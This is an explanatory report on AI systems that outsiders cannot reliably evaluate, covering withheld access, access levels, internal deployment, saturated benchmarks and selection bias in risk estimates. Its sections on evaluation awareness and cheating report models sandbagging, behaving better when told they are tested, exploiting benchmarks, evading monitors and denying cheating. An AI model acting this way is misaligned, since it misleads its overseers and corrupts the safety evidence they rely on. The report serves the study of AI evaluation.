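# Treating Unevaluable AI Systems as a Risk Category

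## What it means for an AI system to be unevaluable

An AI system is unevaluable for a given risk when no one independent of its developer can reliably judge that risk, whatever the reason. A company may keep the model in-house, a government may bar outsiders from it, or outsiders may have full access but no test they can trust. This is a practical problem for anyone who relies on safety testing, including forecasters who estimate the danger from AI, institutes that publish test results and legislators who write rules around those results. They all have to handle such systems somehow, even if only by leaving them out.

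### Safety evaluations

A safety evaluation tests an AI system for a specific danger. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks, has the system attempt them under fixed conditions and scores the results. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. Propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as deceive its users. Others test safeguards by measuring how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how easily a user can get round the refusals with a "jailbreak", a prompt written for that purpose. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such tests as the best available tool for understanding a model's risks, but says there is no perfect answer to how safe a model is.

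*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical capability test. "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluator starts the model at the point of entry, lets it use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and counts the steps it completes.

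Developers run these tests on their own models and publish some of the results, often in a document called a system card. Government institutes such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also run them. So does a small field of independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, SaferAI and Irregular. Developers bring in some of these outsiders themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists three forms this takes: independent evaluations of particular risks, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe the model.

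It is unclear how independent outside evaluators are, because evaluations need data, logs and access to the model, and the developers hold all of these. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers therefore largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

The further a claim goes beyond what was tested, the less the test result supports it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A model that completes "The Last Ones" can attack a small, weakly defended network, but the simulation has no active defenders, so it does not closely resemble a well-guarded company. A model that fails may lack the skill, or the evaluator may not have found the prompts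 and tools that bring it out. UK AISI acknowledges that its own set-up probably underestimates open models slightly for this reason. A capability test therefore establishes a minimum for what a model can do, but it indicates a maximum only to the extent that the evaluator tried hard to bring out the model's abilities.

An evaluation result also does not oblige anyone to act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, compiles 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it.

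### The CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2

On 16 June 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released the language model GLM-5.2. The model is open-weight, meaning Z.ai published its trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run, modify and test it. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's interface, if at all. Z.ai published its own scores for GLM-5.2 on coding and other general benchmarks, but according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the company reported no benchmark results for the model's cyber capabilities, safeguards, or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that the model reads.

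CAISI could fill the gap itself because it could download the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and run them on its own servers. To rule out set-up errors, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step.

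NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model came out. Other evaluators reached much the same view with different tests. UK AISI found the model level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* put it in a similar range to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these evaluators needed Z.ai's permission, and a sceptic with enough computing power could repeat their work.

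Even so, CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 has limits. CAISI tested the weights, not the online service that Z.ai runs for customers, which might behave differently, especially in its safeguards. It tried to defeat the safeguards only through prompts, but anyone who has the weights can alter the model so that it stops refusing. CAISI therefore describes its safeguards results as a "lower bound". It also relied on the developer in one small way, by using a prompt format that Z.ai had supplied, without which GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower.

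### Which risk, which evaluator, which date

The claim that a system is unevaluable is vague unless it specifies the risk, the evaluators who might have tested the system and the date. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 for cyber capabilities and warned readers not to draw inferences about its other capabilities. CAISI asked the model sensitive biological questions and scored whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. These scores measure the model's willingness to help but do not show how useful its help would be.

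Some risks lie outside the model. A developer may use its models internally under weak supervision, or protect them poorly against theft. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluations so far have been done without access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the safeguards there. Open weights don't solve this problem, because GLM-5.2's parameters don't show how well Z.ai secures its own computers.

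Whether a system can be evaluated depends partly on who is evaluating it, because some evaluators have more access than others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, could not finish a cyber benchmark on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. CAISI had no such trouble with the closed models in its GLM-5.2 comparison. It ran the capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off, while the public versions have those safeguards on. One outsider's failed attempt is therefore evidence about that outsider's access, and it shows that a system is unevaluable only if no other independent party could have done better.

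The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights were due. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes could run only some of their tests. Their overall estimate of its cyber capability therefore came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. Kimi K3 was partly evaluable that week, and UK AISI planned to test it on the same basis as other open models once the weights were out.

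Updates can also make an evaluable system unevaluable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties the access to assess them again. If the new version has open weights, outsiders can at least assess it themselves. By September 2026 Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, and both CAISI and Anthropic assessed it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, which is a reason to want a second opinion, and the open weights make one possible.

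A system can be untested without being unevaluable. An open-weight model may have no outside test results on the day of its release, but any institute with the hardware can start testing it immediately.

### Hard to understand, unreported, untestable

People describe AI systems as "black boxes" or "opaque" for several largely unrelated reasons. One is technical. A neural network performs its task through the interaction of billions of learned numbers, and often even its developers cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Another is secrecy. Söderlund (2025) separates the two in *High-risk AI transparency?* and points out that trade secrecy can make even a simple decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, a black box to everyone outside the firm. The word "opacity" is most useful for this second condition, the lack of outside access and information.

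Outsiders may be able to test a system even if its inner workings are hard to understand and its developer has published no test results. GLM-5.2 is a large neural network, as hard to understand internally as others of its kind, and Z.ai published no cyber results for it. CAISI could still measure its cyber capabilities, because testing what a model does doesn't require understanding how it works.

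COMPAS is a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes it as a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess if its method were not a trade secret. Even without knowing its formula, outsiders have been able to evaluate the risk of wrong or skewed predictions by testing the program's accuracy. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as others, and the researchers Dressel and Farid found it only marginally more accurate than untrained volunteers.

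A developer can publish a long safety report on a closed model without giving outsiders any means to check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that system cards often leave out details of method and differ widely in how they describe third parties' role. If nobody outside the developer can rerun the tests, readers have only the developer's word for the results. The report may well be accurate, and it is better evidence than no report, but the developer has the most to gain from a good result. By the definition above, the model remains unevaluable for the risks the report covers.

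Even full access to a model does not guarantee a reliable judgement, because some recent models show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that has this ability and can also deceive could appear benign in tests and behave differently in use. Rost argues that disclosure solves the problem of secrecy but not this one. A test that finds a dangerous capability remains valid, because a model can hide a skill it has but cannot complete a 32-step attack without the skill. A test that finds good behaviour is much easier to doubt. An open-weight model could therefore be evaluable for hacking but not for deception.

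### Where the blank goes

An untested system leaves a blank in at least three places. Take first an estimate of risk. Suppose an analyst adds up the expected harm from a group of *n* AI systems:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

If she has evidence about every system except the last and drops that system's term, she gets the same total as if she had set rₙ to zero. She may not believe rₙ is zero, but her total no longer reflects her doubt. Counts of known problems also treat missing evidence as zero. The Belfer Center study drew its findings from published evaluations, which suits a study of how companies respond to them. But if someone used such a count to rank developers by safety, a developer whose models nobody had tested would have a perfect record.

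Tables of results have empty cells. CAISI's comparison has two gaps in the column for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, and treats them differently. For ExploitBench the cell reads "N/A". For a second cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive, CAISI had results on only some of the tasks and filled in an estimate of 32%, marked as such. The estimate comes from item response theory, a method from human exam scoring. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and sets the probability of success at

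pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

An evaluator can estimate θᵢ from the tasks a model attempted and use it to predict the model's score on the rest. If a model has no results, every value of θᵢ fits the data equally well, so the formula cannot predict its scores. Such a model usually has no row in the table, so a reader looking there for the most dangerous system will not see it.

Safety rules can also fail to cover untested models, though this gap is harder to see. Many rules, including those that developers set themselves, require a developer to add safeguards or hold a model back if testing shows that it can do some dangerous thing. Without a test, this requirement never takes effect, so the untested model faces the same obligations as one that passed.

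In each of these places, a missing test result ends up meaning "no known risk", usually without anyone having decided that it should. An analyst could instead assume that an untested system resembles the tested ones, or assume something worse. An institute could report "unknown" as a separate result. A legislator could attach consequences to that result, up to the ban that some have proposed on systems that cannot be safely tested. Which of these is reasonable depends a good deal on why the system wasn't tested.

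## Why some AI systems cannot be evaluated

Outsiders may be unable to evaluate an AI system because they are refused access or given too little to reach a firm conclusion. Even with all the access they asked for, their tests sometimes fail because the model recognises them or because they are too easy for it. Developers could remove some of these obstacles now, but nobody can yet remove the others.

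### Access withheld or delayed

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and gave access only to approved partners. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company declined to let UK AISI test the model before release, although similar US organisations had access. Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from its pre-release testing.

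It is unclear who made that decision. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that in June the US government temporarily imposed export restrictions on two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic pulled both. The administration then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the administration also began approving the two companies' lists of partners. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but the CNBC sources on whom the story relies dispute this.

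Anthropic may therefore have kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute because US officials wanted it to. In its launch announcement, the company said that only US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to bring in international partners. However, Jones (2026) notes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. If the US government already had a general rule against early British testing, OpenAI wasn't following it. It is safest to conclude that Anthropic made the decision itself, possibly under pressure.

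The White House's role is clearer for the next models. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects these releases with the dispute. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story. The administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to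 reconcile with the institute's test of Astra. The companies could in principle have refused, because the request was not an order, but the export restrictions in June gave them reason to comply.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already dropped its request, in a story The Straits Times carried as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as being "very confident" about testing the latest models, but also as warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Companies give the institute access voluntarily, so Britain's main recourse was to lobby, and the Telegraph says Narayan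 did so.

UK AISI could not inspect Mythos 5.1, but the model was not necessarily unevaluable, since US organisations had access to it and could have reached a sound judgement. Others might not have learned of that judgement, however. In August the Trump administration met technology companies to agree on a security review for closed models before release, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House would publish the details. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI. If one government tests a model and keeps the results to itself, forecasters elsewhere learn nothing from those tests about the model's risks.

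Even a short delay in access is a problem, because testing a model before release can change the release. An evaluator who has to wait for the public version can only describe a model that people already use. The public version is also harder to assess, since its safeguards can hide what the model can do and usage limits can keep the evaluator from running enough trials.

### Access that is too shallow

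Evaluators who do get access often get only a little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from the information the developer discloses and the time the evaluator has. It describes three levels of model access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next token, and often the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own data). White-box access lets the evaluator see and alter all the internal signals.

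The paper combines these into three access levels, published in January 2026:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | What an evaluator can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training and the option to switch off safety filters | Basic facts about training topics, the system prompt and safeguards | At least 20 business days | Obvious vulnerabilities and capabilities that prompting brings out |
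| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and token probabilities | A detailed description of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Hidden behaviours that fine-tuning brings out, and more exact estimates of how often a behaviour occurs |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Capabilities and behaviours that prompting misses entirely, possibly including deliberate underperformance |

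A little arithmetic shows why prompting alone can miss things. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of runs, and the evaluator tries *n* independent runs. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer in each run, an evaluator with time for 1,000 runs has just under a 10% chance of seeing one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 runs, a number that users of a popular model may pass within minutes. Token probabilities help because the evaluator can see that the model gave a dangerous answer some small chance even in a run where it produced a safe one. More time also helps because the evaluator can repeat failed tests and build new ones suited to the model.

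In practice, outside evaluators have had much less time than these levels would allow. Charnock and colleagues report that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week, while 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. No company appeared to have offered anyone more than 20 business days. Companies had sometimes given deeper access by allowing fine-tuning or showing token probabilities, but no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

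Evaluators also rely on what a developer tells them about its internal tests. When the independent evaluator METR assessed an OpenAI model, OpenAI assured it that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This assurance is better than none, but METR could not check it against the results. The survey behind the taxonomy used public information, so it may have missed private arrangements, and it predates the models of late 2026.

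Government institutes now seem to get better access than most evaluators, at least for cyber risk. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which let the institute measure what the models can do instead of how often they refuse. SaferAI, a nonprofit, had no such access, and its benchmark run failed because Claude Opus 4.7 kept refusing.

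Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and probe its filters learns how to get past them, and a leak could pass that knowledge to attackers. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a launch or leave the evaluator with a different version from the one the company releases. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site work, and they consider AL2 "clearly within reach". Their case is more convincing for AL2, most of whose elements companies have already provided at one time or another, than for AL3. The tools that would let outsiders study a model without exposing its secrets are still too slow for the largest computations, and the comparison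 with auditors in other industries doesn't show that anyone could safely hand over the internals of a frontier model.

### Systems used only inside the developer

Every model is at first available only to its developer, whose staff may already be using it for real work. Outside evaluators usually see none of this. One risk is that the model could act against instructions on the company's own network and cause harm before customers know it exists.

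OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives an unusually full account of this period. OpenAI would not let staff use the model until it had passed an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. It also isolated the model more strictly than before and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

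Tasks from a company's own daily work are probably a better guide to a model's behaviour than any an outsider could invent, but an outsider cannot rerun them. This result needs checking because the same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when researchers instructed it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less, or that the monitors catch less of what it does. OpenAI points out that the evasion findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that its other evaluations show Astra breaking security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Both points support the first explanation. An independent evaluator with the logs could test that explanation, but readers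 of the overview cannot.

Some of this information eventually reaches the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a separate section on the internal deployment of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. But OpenAI chose to describe those models. A model that its developer never announces has no public system card, and outsiders can't test it and may not know that it exists.

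A developer could allow inspection during this period without releasing anything, by bringing evaluators onto its premises or giving them its full internal test reports. The *Embedded Assessments* proposal has outsiders work with live internal systems, and AL3 includes both the internal reports and the rules on which employees may use a model.

### Models that recognise tests

Even full access would not settle every question, because a model could still recognize that it is being evaluated. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can make a model look less dangerous than it is: it may underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may act more cooperatively than it otherwise would.

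The ability to detect evaluations has spread quickly. In June 2026 the research lab Neo Research found that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the test scenario was probably fictional. The model is open-weight, so evaluators can run it as often as they like, but this doesn't stop it from noticing tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 as another model with the ability. In December OpenAI acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*).

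A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations on current models. The direction and size of that influence are harder to determine.

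*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and other obstacles during long tasks in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what most people would expect. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

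A smaller experiment found a change in the more worrying direction, with an Anthropic model misbehaving less when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also took hardly any shortcuts in most of the other environments where they had been planted, yet it still exploited an unplanted flaw in an ordinary coding benchmark. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and later withdrew the post's more dramatic original title.

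These two findings may be easier to reconcile than they look. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour said both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour, and the second detail is close to the kind of information that moved the results in Hsu and Arnesen's study. On this reading, the results depend on what the model believes the evaluator wants. If so, no fixed correction will work, because awareness of a test can push the result either way, depending on a guess that the model may not write down. Marking down every good result by some amount would work only if awareness always made models look safer.

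Recognition can distort capability scores too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 identified a web research benchmark and obtained the answers, so its score no longer measured only its search ability. Models can also cheat without this kind of recognition. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models UK AISI examined for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A completed task is good evidence of skill only after the evaluator has checked how the model completed it.

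Deliberate underperformance is worse because it may leave no evidence to check. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so without its monitors noticing. This does not show that the model underperforms without being instructed to, but it weakens the usual safeguard of reading the model's written reasoning for signs of strategy.

The main argument for giving evaluators access to a model's internals is that they need evidence the model has less control over if its outputs and written reasoning can both mislead. Apollo Research raised this worry about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception in tests might have reflected awareness of the tests rather than honesty. Charnock and colleagues note that white-box methods, such as training a simple detector on a model's internal signals, have proved the most useful for uncovering possible sandbagging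 in open models. Access to internals would improve evaluators' chances of reaching a reliable judgement but would not guarantee one. A detector that works on a model whose deception the researchers arranged themselves may miss deception that arises in training, and nobody outside the companies had tried these methods on a closed model when the Charnock paper appeared.

### Tests that models have outgrown

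A test can also stop being informative because models pass it too easily. "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, was difficult enough in early 2026 to separate the strongest models from the rest. Then a new version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the previous version. The new version also completed "Cooling Tower", a test on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

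UK AISI responded with a harder simulation called Zero Energy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as the most difficult range the institute had built. Earlier ranges contained an attack path for the model to find, but Zero Energy's designers did not plant one. They modelled the likely threats, had the network's design reviewed for security, and left the model to find any remaining weakness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range in its first published trial.

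Item response theory, which CAISI used to fill in a missing score, estimates a model's ability θ from which tasks it solves. If a model solves every task, a higher θ always fits the results better, so the best estimate is infinite. The evaluator knows that θ is high but not how high, so two successive models with perfect scores look identical even if the second is much more dangerous.

Some cyber tests can still tell strong models apart. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" tier. Evaluators can also update a test once models reach its maximum score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous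 three months. The lower score suggests that the new flaws were harder, or that the model had in some way already been exposed to the old ones. Either way, the rebuilt benchmark can again tell strong models apart.

A test that a model has saturated is still more useful than no test, because it shows the least the model can do. UK AISI cannot set an upper limit on GPT-6.2 Astra's capabilities, but it can say that the model broke into a carefully designed network without help, which is enough to justify precautions. OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the first of its models to reach it. A saturated test cannot provide an upper limit, however carefully the evaluator runs it. This is a problem when someone needs that limit, for instance to show that a new model adds no danger beyond the last one.

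### Who could remove each obstacle

Developers could fix the shallow access and most of the secrecy around internal systems, because they decide how long an evaluator has, whether the safeguards are on and whether outsiders see the internal test reports. Each of these changes would involve expense, delay or security risk, but companies have accepted some of these drawbacks before. If Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back on its own initiative, that is also a barrier the developer could remove.

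The White House asked for the September delay and withdrew the request less than three weeks after the press reported it. OpenAI and Anthropic had some freedom to refuse, so they share responsibility, but the delay is not evidence that either company had something to hide. The export restrictions in June left Anthropic with even less choice. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company or a government is withholding a model, and in this case it took a month of press reports to establish even part of the answer.

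No one can yet eliminate evaluation awareness. More realistic tests should reduce it, and developers could make it easier to study by giving evaluators access to model internals, but no evaluator has a method that reliably shows how a model would behave if it were sure that no one was testing it. Tests that have become too easy are simpler to fix because people keep building harder ones, but the new tests don't stay hard for long. A new range takes skilled people months to design, and the next model may solve it as soon as it is released.

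Removing one of these obstacles can expose another. Suppose Anthropic had given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in August for a week, the same time that evaluators of its earlier models had. The institute could have measured the model's hacking skill up to the limit of its tests, and might have found some ways around its safeguards. It would have had too little time to look for rare behaviours, and could not have known for sure whether the model would continue to behave well after the test. Anthropic or Washington could therefore have made Mythos 5.1 evaluable for some cyber risks, but not for deception.

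## How leaving out closed systems distorts risk estimates

An analyst estimating how common dangerous AI systems are can use only the systems that someone has tested. If evaluators had missed the others by chance, having results for 40 systems instead of 100 would widen her margin of error without making her estimate more likely to be too low than too high. Selection bias arises when the systems with results differ systematically from those without. A health department that inspected only the restaurants that invited it in would find few dirty kitchens, and doubling the number of inspections would not make its estimate more accurate.

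The size of the error depends on how unevenly evaluators reach dangerous and safe systems. Call a system hazardous if a sound test would put it above some danger threshold, and let h be the share of all systems that are hazardous. If evaluators test a hazardous system with probability a and a safe one with probability b, the rate h₁ among tested systems satisfies

h₁ / (1 − h₁) = (a / b) × h / (1 − h)

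If evaluators are equally likely to reach hazardous and safe systems (a = b), the hazard rate in their results equals the true rate (h₁ = h). If they are half as likely to reach a hazardous system as a safe one, the odds of hazard in their results are half the true odds, however many systems they test.

### Why the gaps are probably not random

Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) set out the standard way of thinking about such gaps. In his sense, data are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst can observe. The name is a little misleading, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. For instance, evaluators might test far more open-weight models than closed ones. The analyst can correct for this as long as hazardous and safe models within each group are equally likely to have been tested.

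Suppose she has results for 20 open-weight systems, one of them hazardous, and for 20 closed systems, three of them hazardous. Her raw rate is 4 in 40, or 10%. If she knows that 30 of the 100 systems in the world have open weights and 70 are closed, she can weight the two groups by their true sizes:

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%

Reweighting the known results cannot correct the estimate if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after the analyst has allowed for everything she can observe. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". The untested closed systems would then differ from the tested ones in ways that her observations don't account for. She cannot tell from her results alone whether this is the case, because she would need the missing values to check.

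Untested AI systems probably belong in this second situation, because several obstacles to testing are tied to how dangerous a system is. Anthropic's limits on Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request to delay British testing make most sense for models with strong hacking skills, so outsiders tend to lose access to the models that would score highest. Saturated benchmarks and deliberate underperformance are also problems mainly with capable models. And a developer usually has its own test results before it decides what to publish or whom to give access to, so it can base those decisions on them.

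Other systems go untested because they are small or old and nobody thinks they are worth an evaluator's time. Their absence also depends on the risk that testing would have measured, but it makes the estimate too high rather than too low.

### What the known results can establish

Let s be the share of systems that evaluators have tested, h₁ the hazard rate among those and h₀ the unknown rate among the rest. The overall rate is then

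h = s·h₁ + (1 − s)·h₀

This is an identity, true whatever the numbers are. Subtracting it from h₁ gives the error that an analyst makes if she reports the tested rate as the rate for all systems:

h₁ − h = (1 − s)(h₁ − h₀)

If a risk estimate uses only tested systems, its error is the untested share of all systems multiplied by the difference in average hazard between tested and untested systems. The error is zero only if evaluators have tested every system or the two groups are equally hazardous on average.

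From the late 1980s the economist Charles Manski worked out how much one can conclude in such cases without assuming anything about h₀. A rate cannot be below 0 or above 1, so putting those two values into the identity gives the lowest and highest possible values of h:

s·h₁ ≤ h ≤ s·h₁ + (1 − s)

The distance between these bounds is 1 − s, the untested share. Testing the same systems more carefully would make h₁ more accurate but would not reduce this distance.

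Take an illustrative population of 100 systems, of which evaluators have tested 40 and found 4 to be hazardous. The reported rate is 10%. What the rate is among all 100 depends on the other 60:

| Assumption about the 60 untested systems | Hazardous systems among them | Rate among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None is hazardous | 0 | 4% |
| They are a third as hazardous as the tested ones | 2 | 6% |
| They are equally hazardous | 6 | 10% |
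| They are three times as hazardous | 18 | 22% |
| All are hazardous | 60 | 64% |

The range of 4% to 64% looks too wide to be useful, and few people would defend either end. An analyst can narrow it by making a modest assumption and stating it. If she assumes that untested systems are at least as hazardous as tested ones, the range becomes 10% to 64%. If she assumes they are at most as hazardous, it becomes 4% to 10%. The reported rate of 10% is at the edge of both ranges, so it is a sensible central estimate only if she expects the two groups to be equally hazardous. Choosing a single value of h₀ when a decision requires one is a separate problem.

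In the 22% case, evaluators reached 4 of the 22 hazardous systems (18%) and 36 of the 78 safe ones (46%). The reported rate can be less than half the true rate without anyone hiding very much.

The bounds also assume that the test results are correct. If the tests missed half of the hazardous systems among the 40, then 8 of the 40 were hazardous and the range for all 100 is 8% to 68%. Evaluation awareness could cause such misses, and so could an evaluator's commercial interests. The blog post *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* simulates two companies that each sell training data and also grade models, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for their staff. Neither grader was told to favour its own side, but the GPT-4o grader preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers in 51% of comparisons, while the Claude grader preferred that model in only 39%.

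### How many results are missing

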